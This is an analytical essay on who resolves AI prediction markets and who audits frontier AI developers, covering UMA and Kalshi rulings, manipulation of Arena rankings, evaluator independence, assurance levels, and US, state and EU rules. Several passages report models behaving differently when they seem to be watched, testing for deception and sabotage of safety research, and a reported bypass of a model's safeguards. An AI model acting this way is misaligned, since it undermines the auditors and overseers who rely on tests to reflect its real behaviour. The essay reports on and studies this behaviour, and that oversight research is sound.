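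OpenZeppelin found 13 problems, none of them critical, and its review is good evidence about mistakes in the code. The review provides almost no evidence about capture, because OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone with special permissions would act honestly and competently, and it excluded flaws that only a malicious insider could exploit.

### Rulings by an exchange's staff

Kalshi's staff can rule quickly, and its customers know which company to blame and which regulator to complain to. Polymarket handed disputes to UMA in 2022, and Chepkova writes that this strengthened Polymarket's legal argument that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the CFTC's reach.

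Polymarket and Kalshi both had markets on who would perform in the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, and the two markets settled differently for the rapper Cardi B. She appeared briefly in the background, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket's market resolved to "Yes". Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, which seemed to point to "No", but it was unclear whether she had sung. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi invoked a rule giving it sole discretion in ambiguous cases, froze a market with $47.3 million in trading, and settled it at the last traded price. "No" contracts paid 74 cents and "Yes" contracts paid 26 cents.

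When Kalshi settled at the last price, a trader who had bought "No" at 90 cents lost 16 cents on each contract, and one who had bought it at 50 cents made 24 cents. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) described the settlement as essentially giving out refunds, but a refund would have returned what each trader had paid. The last price partly reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would rule. If traders came to expect settlement at the last price, they would have a reason to try to move that price just before a freeze.

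A trader who had backed "Yes" filed a complaint with the CFTC, seeking about $3,700. The CFTC stressed that exchanges write their own rulebooks and that it does not dictate them. So the CFTC regulates Kalshi but has shown little interest in deciding what counts as a performance.

Weeks later Kalshi faced angrier customers over a market on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. After an attack killed him, traders who held "Yes" expected $1 a contract. Kalshi instead applied a clause on death in the market's rules and paid them the last price before his death. It also refunded the trading fees. Exchanges have good reason not to reward people for a killing, and the clause already existed, so Kalshi did not strictly change the rules. But many traders had understood the question from its title, and death is one of the most obvious ways a leader leaves office.

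Staff rulings concentrate power in one company, while a token vote spreads it among people whose interests are harder to see. Kalshi's two disputes involved broad discretion and confusing rules, but there was no sign that its staff had bet on the result. Conflicts of interest are routine at UMA, but anyone can analyze its votes on the blockchain, which is how the Journal found the conflicts. Outsiders can't analyze the deliberations of Kalshi's staff in the same way.

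*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* explores another option, in which language models interpret the rules and humans decide only the truly ambiguous cases. This could be cheap and fast, and a model has no position in the market. But a question about AI may involve the company that developed the model.

### Forecasts without a payout

Metaculus can reverse a ruling more easily than a market can. Its published rules allow staff to resolve a question again if they later find that the first ruling was wrong, and they then recalculate the scores. A market that has paid its winners would have to get the money back from them.

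Staff can also decline to rule. They resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. In both cases the forecasts don't count. This is fair to the forecasters, but it leaves a gap in the data for anyone studying how well people predict AI progress, since the cancelled questions are often the ones where something unexpected happened.

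One of the platform's best-known AI questions shows how much can be left to judgment. The question, opened in 2020, is when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and a single system must pass several tests to qualify. One is a conversation test of the kind used to award the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that is no longer held. Another is a good score on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, by a system that has seen fewer than ten such exams in training. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, so hardly any leading model could meet that condition, and outsiders couldn't verify it if one did. Forecasters have argued in the comments for years about how literally to read these terms. Someone who expects a strict reading should give a much later date than someone who expects a lenient one, even if they agree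 about what AI will be able to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in a question about the general pace of AI. The question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists predict what share of the panel will choose each description at the end of 2030. No outside event can make the wording obsolete. But the panelists are predicting each other's opinions, much like the beauty contest among UMA's voters, and the answer could shift if the membership changes. A panelist might also be tempted to choose the description that makes an old forecast look good, although one opinion among several hundred would make little difference.

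### Markets that settle on Arena's ranking

Many markets about AI avoid these arguments over wording by naming a leaderboard as the resolution source. Polymarket uses Arena for questions about which company has the best model. The table compares the clauses in two of its markets, as given in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

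| Clause | Best model at the end of 2026 | Any model reaching a set score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding moment | The ranking at noon, Eastern time, on 31 December | Any time up to 11:59 p.m., Eastern time, on 31 December |
| Style control | Off | Off |
| Ties in rank | The higher score wins, using unrounded values, and then the company whose name comes first in the alphabet | Not relevant |
| Arena temporarily unavailable | The market stays open and resolves at the first check after Arena returns | The market stays open until Arena returns |
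| Arena permanently unavailable | The market uses "another resolution source", which it doesn't name | "No" |

Both markets use scores without style control, Arena's correction for long and heavily formatted answers, but Arena now applies it by default. A trader who looks only at the default page may therefore be following the wrong ranking. Arena is also free to remove the option to turn style control off. If it did, the source would still be available and neither fallback would clearly apply. Polymarket could issue a clarification, and UMA's voters might make the final decision about which of Arena's scores to use.

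The market on reaching a set score is more exposed to changes at Arena. Arena's formula depends only on the gaps between ratings, so Arena could add 50 points to every model's score for a technical reason without changing the ranking. The market on the best model would be unaffected, but every "Yes" contract with a target just above the old top score could pay $1. Recalculating a single model's score, as Arena did for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, could settle either kind of market.

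The fallback clauses also create different incentives. If Arena closed permanently, holders of "No" contracts in the score market would win automatically. In the other market, someone would have to choose a new source after traders could already see which company would benefit from each option.

Studies have found that between several hundred and about a thousand rigged votes could shift a model's rank on Arena. A trader who managed this would not need any UMA tokens to sway the ruling, because an honest ruling would follow the manipulated ranking. The two markets in the table had attracted only about $10,000 and $89,000 in trading, too little to repay a serious attempt, but a market worth millions with the same clauses could make one profitable.

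### Betting on an employer's releases

Private testing on Arena also gives some people advance knowledge. A developer's staff may know weeks ahead how an unreleased model scored, and Arena's staff may know this about several developers' models. Release dates are even easier for insiders to predict, since a few employees choose them.

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose the trades. Wired also cited an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 13 new accounts with no trading history that had together bet more than $300,000 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but blockchain records don't show where a wallet's owner works, and some of the accounts could have belonged to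 outsiders acting on a rumor.

American prosecutors have started to pursue insiders in other fields. In April 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported the arrest of an American special forces soldier who had made more than $400,000 from bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Steptoe notes that the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan expects more cases involving prediction markets.

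Insider trading can make a forecast more accurate, because the price moves toward what the insiders know. An official who wants to know whether a powerful model will come out next week might welcome it. But other traders lose money to insiders they can't beat, and if they leave, the market will be less informative on questions no insider can answer, such as whether AI will cause a serious accident within five years. An employee with a large bet may also try to change the outcome. For example, an employee who has bet on a June release has a financial reason to vote against delaying the model for more safety tests.

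## Who audits AI developers, and who chooses the auditor?

Outside evaluators can test a released model without asking anyone, but they need the developer's permission to test one before release or to read the company's internal records. The developer therefore usually decides who assesses an unreleased model, and when.

### Evaluation or audit?

Several small organizations test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behavior. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from its testers. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon and whether their safeguards would prevent it.

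This work is mostly evaluation, which measures what a model does in a set of tests. An audit judges a company against a standard, and often requires interviews and internal documents as well as tests. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and disclaimed providing meaningful oversight.

Readers of a launch announcement can easily mistake a test of the model for an audit of its developer. Suppose a developer reports that an outside group tested its new model for two weeks and found no sign that it could carry out a cyberattack unaided. That is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how well the company protects the model from theft or whether its employees already use a more capable one.

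METR accepts free model access and computing power from developers but takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the short profile *METR*. It therefore has no fee to lose by publishing bad news, but it could lose access, and it needs to see the newest models early to study them. Under the honesty condition, access can therefore play the same role as a client's fee.

If developers don't pay their evaluators, the money must come from elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes donations as unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale required. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee, but developers might still collectively influence evaluators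 if their association chose who received the money.

### Access, time and edits

SecureBio has tested several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It publishes the terms on which it works. These terms expand on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations.

| Matter | SecureBio's terms | What still depends on the developer |
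|---|---|---|
| Access | It tests versions as close as possible to the final product, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training | Whether to provide them |
| Money | It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and discloses any funding | Whether to agree to an assessment on these terms |
| Methods | It chooses its own methods and keeps some test questions private | Whether to honor the ban on training models on the tests |
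| Publication | It writes its own report and publishes it alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate | Which information to identify as confidential business information, so that SecureBio can redact it |

SecureBio doesn't let developers remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also promises to disclose when it had too little access, so readers can tell a clean result from a test it couldn't run properly.

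An evaluator may need the developer's approval to publish its report. When METR published its findings on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR said its other published reports had not been subject to this requirement. The requirement gave OpenAI the power to block a finding from publication, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI changed one.

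Evaluators also need time, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, makes this point in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* and argues that evaluators need to repeat their tests and keep up with model updates. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every thousand runs, on average. An evaluator with time for 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

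An evaluator can refuse to work on poor terms, but the developer may then turn to a less demanding one or go without an outside assessment. Standards such as AEF-1 become more effective as more evaluators adopt them, because developers then have fewer evaluators to turn to for easier terms. Governments are also trying to define good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, offers guidance on third-party evaluation in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but such guidance doesn't oblige developers to give evaluators access.

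### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, these evaluators would see roughly as much as its internal risk staff do, and they could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavorable.

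Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that critics objected to both the seating arrangements and the redactions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that embedded auditors become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

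Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. An auditor who receives a million files and no explanation, he said, gets no more done than one who receives nothing. But the contact that lets auditors understand a company may also make them sympathetic to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move between industry and audit jobs, in either direction. These would stop an auditor from going straight to a job at the audited company, but they wouldn't prevent friendships between auditors and its staff.

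The redactions are harder for outsiders to assess because almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as proprietary, including the reason a safeguard failed. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. An independent person who could read the full report and reject unjustified redactions would help, but how much would depend largely on who appointed them.

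The model may also behave differently with an auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that frontier models changed their behavior depending on who the user appeared to be, even on the same task. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they make it risky to assume that a model will behave the same way with the public as it did with an auditor working from the developer's offices. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

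### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out a much broader kind of audit than most evaluators now perform. It would cover four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack
- unintended behavior, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

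Auditors would look at the whole company, including how its leaders make safety decisions and how staff use unreleased models. A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for instance if someone steals it.

The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | How the audit works | What it lets the auditor conclude | Could an auditor do it now? |
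|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a system, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly how that system behaves, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer points taken on trust | It is a near-term goal for the leading developers |
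| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Company-wide conclusions with greater confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | That the company did not materially deceive the auditor | No |

For example, suppose a developer states that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons on every copy of its model. An AAL-1 auditor could attack the filter on the copy it was given and report how often the filter failed. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview engineers and inspect records to see whether some customers or employees use the model without the filter. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't built a special copy for the test and hidden the others. Meta's use of a customized Llama 4 on Arena shows that a tested model can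 differ from the released one, although in that case the public could soon compare the two.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for companies near the leading edge. AAL-1, the lowest level, already describes the best current assessments, so most of today's assessments probably fall short of it. According to the paper, reaching the highest levels would require new auditing techniques and much greater auditing capacity, as well as more access to companies' files.

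A certificate can also go out of date quickly. If a developer changes a filter a week after the audit, the audit's conclusion may no longer hold. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. Automated checks would monitor fast changes, while auditors would periodically reassess slower-moving matters such as a company's safety culture.

To protect independence, the paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also urges work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The levels don't measure independence very well, since an auditor with excellent access could still want the company to hire it again the next year.

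Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that stand to gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but they also know firsthand what current assessments lack.

### What developers want from outsiders

The companies' view is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside work as a complement to internal testing and excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance. It distinguishes three jobs a developer might give an outsider.

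Confirmation means checking the developer's work, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold. The assessor might also ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. For robustness, assessors choose their own methods and try to find what the developer missed. Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as specialists in a classified subject.

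Supplementation can make a model safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance, because the assessor has in effect joined the developer's testing team. A company could describe all three jobs as "third-party assessment", so readers would need to know which one the assessor did.

The Forum has good reasons for wanting internal teams to do most of the testing. These teams know the model best, and only a few outside groups can do the work. Rerunning a complicated evaluation may also require the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical copy of the model, which a company may not be able to share safely. But the report also gives reasons not to rely on internal teams alone. Outsiders who repeat a test often find mistakes in how the developer ran it, or that small changes in wording alter the result.

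The report suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, with more independent testing for models near one. This would save scarce expertise. However, the developer's own tests help determine how close a model is judged to be. If those tests underestimate a model, it will also get less outside scrutiny.

Developers would also decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to set their own criteria and to widen an audit as problems emerge. An auditor who finds a weak filter could then investigate how the company approved it, which a contract for a single confirmation test might not allow.

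Individual developers have gone further than the Forum. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. The developer would apparently still choose the evaluator, but governments and industry would set standards for who qualifies.

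### The White House accord

The six companies agreed to hire auditors by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

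The board committee is a sensible addition because it lets auditors report a serious failure to someone other than the managers responsible. But its members still owe their duties to the company. The four layers include reports to the board but none to the public, so a company could meet all four without outsiders learning what the auditor found.

Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

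The original commitments had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by the end of the year each company would hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, as Stan reported. Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim to" convene its independent board committee by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post.

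A company may hire its auditor a month before it sets the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Early advice from the auditor could improve those controls, but an auditor who helps design a control will later find it harder to judge that control impartially.

The auditor's task is also vague. Under the September accord, the outsider assesses whether controls work, but the December announcement mentions hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a yearly visit to continuous access. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the hiring deadline even if the auditor never reaches an opinion.

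### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit a frontier developer or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ widely in rigor. One might give a specialist team months of access, while the other might hire a consultant to review a few policy documents.

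Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if the rules required accreditation. Her central criticism doesn't depend on that interest, since anyone can see that the accord lacks these definitions. Her remedy deserves more caution. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts before work starts, and have their work independently reviewed, with accreditation "where appropriate". Strict accreditation could keep out incompetent firms but also exclude a small research group that knows more about deceptive models than any accounting firm.

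Desai thinks an assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance firms, which have more experience with evidence, governance and internal controls. In her view, neither background qualifies a person to judge everything. Chiodo goes further and argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, since it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

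*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another auditor, the firm A-LIGN, makes a similar case. It argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. The argument is self-interested but plausible, because a developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if buyers can't tell it from a superficial one.

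According to Desai, the AICPA, the professional body for American certified public accountants, has already joined with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification under AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and its certification includes technical tests that the assessor repeats every quarter.

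The certificate would help a business decide whether to let an AI agent handle customers' records, and quarterly tests suit products that change often. It addresses governments' concerns about frontier models much less directly. An agent could pass tests for leaking customer data even if the model behind it could help a terrorist, or if the developer had ignored a warning from its own safety team. A company that offered the certificate as proof of frontier safety would be overstating what it covers.

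### What the law requires

American law so far requires very little outside auditing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose information about their risk assessments, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced.

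| Rule | Outside assessment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Binding |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Binding, with civil penalties |
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign, and one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
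| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

A California developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the disclosure rule by saying so. The disclosure at least lets readers compare companies, and it may embarrass one that never uses outside evaluators.

The EU code is stricter. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the public across the EU. The company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators. The company first judges whether either exception applies, and the second is easy to claim while few evaluators exist. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, almost a year after the code appeared, the EU's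 AI Office was still seeking advice on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators.

Illinois was the first American state to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain how the audit works:

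1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer retains an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety.
2. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and assesses its internal controls.
3. The auditor's report explains every deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary, and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

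The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This presumably rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but not one who hopes to be hired again the next year.

Under the act, developers partly write the standard they are audited against. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the auditor checks that it did. A company with a modest framework might pass more easily than one that promised ambitious tests and missed a few. The act does specify topics that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of unreleased models. It also limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over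 $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore give a clean opinion without examining a chatbot's effect on suicidal users, which Brundage and colleagues would include in an audit.

Officials may see no more than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but might need to read it before deciding whether to sue.

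Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A public report of serious failures would probably worry them more than the fine. Levi and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial could lead a company to fix problems. It could also show the company how strict an auditor is before it has to publish that auditor's report.

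DLA Piper says that Congress is also considering independent audits, and that a bipartisan pair of legislators has released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

### Licensing private verifiers

Another approach is for a government to license auditors and leave the auditing to them. California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed this in a 2025 bill, SB 813. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. The attorney general would have had to approve each body's plan for assessing and reducing risk. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given developers a legal defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the certified product.

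Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that legislatures write rules too slowly for AI, and that government agencies struggle to hire enough experts. Private bodies could pay better salaries, revise their tests as models change and try different methods. The attorney general would withdraw the designation of any body that did poor work. In the honesty condition, that threat would raise L, what a verifier loses if caught, because a verifier that lost its designation would lose all its clients at once.

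The legal defense would also attract developers who might ignore a purely voluntary scheme, but it would make an undeserved certificate more valuable. A family harmed by an unsafe product might lose its case because a verifier it had no part in choosing was too lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

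The main fear is that developers would seek out the most lenient verifier. Suppose the state licenses five verifiers, all honest, and each has an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw in a model. If the developer must accept the first verifier's decision, the model has a 20% chance of being wrongly certified. If the developer can quietly approach all five and needs only one approval, that chance rises to 67%, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

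Real verifiers would also differ in their standards, since each would write its own plan, and stricter ones might relax theirs to keep clients, as credit rating agencies have done. The state could set a common minimum and make developers disclose every verifier they approached, including those that refused a certificate. It could also assign verifiers itself, with developers still paying for the work. But the attorney general's office could enforce a common minimum only if it had people able to recognize a lenient assessment of a frontier model. The shortage of such people in government was one of the reasons for using private verifiers.

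## Is a government body a better choice than a private one?

Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, developers still pick their own auditors. A government that distrusts this arrangement can test the models itself.

A government evaluator has no client to lose, so M in the honesty condition is close to zero. It can have legal powers that no private firm has, such as demanding records or taking a product off the market. Its staff can also hold security clearances, which they may need to judge whether a model's advice about nuclear weapons is accurate.

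Officials answer to politicians, who may want a friendly company to look good or a hostile one to look reckless. Government agencies also have too few people who understand the newest models. And keeping sensitive tests secret shields officials from criticism.

### What other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine high-risk fields, eight of them in the United States. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the regulator mainly checks the auditors.

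Public bodies tended to do more of the work under the conditions in the middle column.

| Condition | Favors a public auditor | Favors a private auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Severe, as in nuclear power | Limited, as with radio devices |
| Knowledge of the risk | Uncertain, with few settled standards | Good, with standard tests |
| Cost of checking a company's claims | High, because auditors need inspections or trials | Low |
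| Information the auditor sees | Dangerous if it leaks | Mostly harmless |
| Market | A few large companies | Many companies that need many audits |

Frontier AI has most of the features in the middle column, though Stein and colleagues note that the severity of its risks is still disputed. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern national security or require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and security and run standard benchmarks, while a public body accredits them and penalizes poor work.

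The government can also appoint a private auditor, which then has to satisfy the government rather than the developer to win its next contract. Stein and colleagues warn that this is the ideal case, and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, such as side consulting work.

Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine audit systems doesn't show that public audits work better. They recorded who audits what, but did not measure how well any of the systems performed. They assumed that an audit system works well when the auditor suits the conditions. Politics and history also shaped who became the auditor.

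Their staffing estimates are also rough, but they suggest that a serious public evaluator would need a large staff. American public bodies had about 1,800 people auditing aviation and 1,200 auditing medical devices. After adjusting for the size of each industry, Stein and colleagues concluded that the United States would need hundreds of AI auditors. They based this on an American AI industry worth $25 billion, and the industry has grown enormously since. They also expected some tests to take up to a dozen people for a single threat. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, had "over 30 technical staff" according to an undated page from the institute, enough to study two or three threats at once if each took a dozen people. The institute was growing quickly, so that number is probably out of date.

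### New names and missions

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute that February. The government told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute continued to study how models behave on their own. Its researchers later tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. In October 2026, AISI also reported that filtering the training data of biology models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

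The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. The center kept working on security risks, but it was also told to assess foreign rivals' AI and oppose burdensome foreign rules. That autumn it published an evaluation in which models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. The finding may well have been right, but an agency told to promote American AI has a stake in the result.

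In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The center could still test models, but the public would not learn the results. Neither government needed a new law to change its institute's mission, so a later minister could change it again just as easily.

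### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which told officials to set up a testing process within 60 days:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
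2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners.

The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nonetheless welcomed the tests as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. A government benchmark could detect a dangerous model without relying on the developer's tests. But the benchmark is classified, so outside researchers can't check whether the government set the threshold sensibly.

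### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

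Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. An Anthropic source said that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and that afternoon it received an export control order, which normally limits sales of sensitive technology abroad.

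The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials had several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Officials also believed that Amazon's technique unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). One official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but that it had dismissed the finding as isolated.

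Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government had overreacted.

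Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this particular technique did little harm, but they don't fully address the government's concern, which was also about what somebody might do next. If outsiders had found a minor way around the safeguards within two days, officials could reasonably worry that a more serious one would follow.

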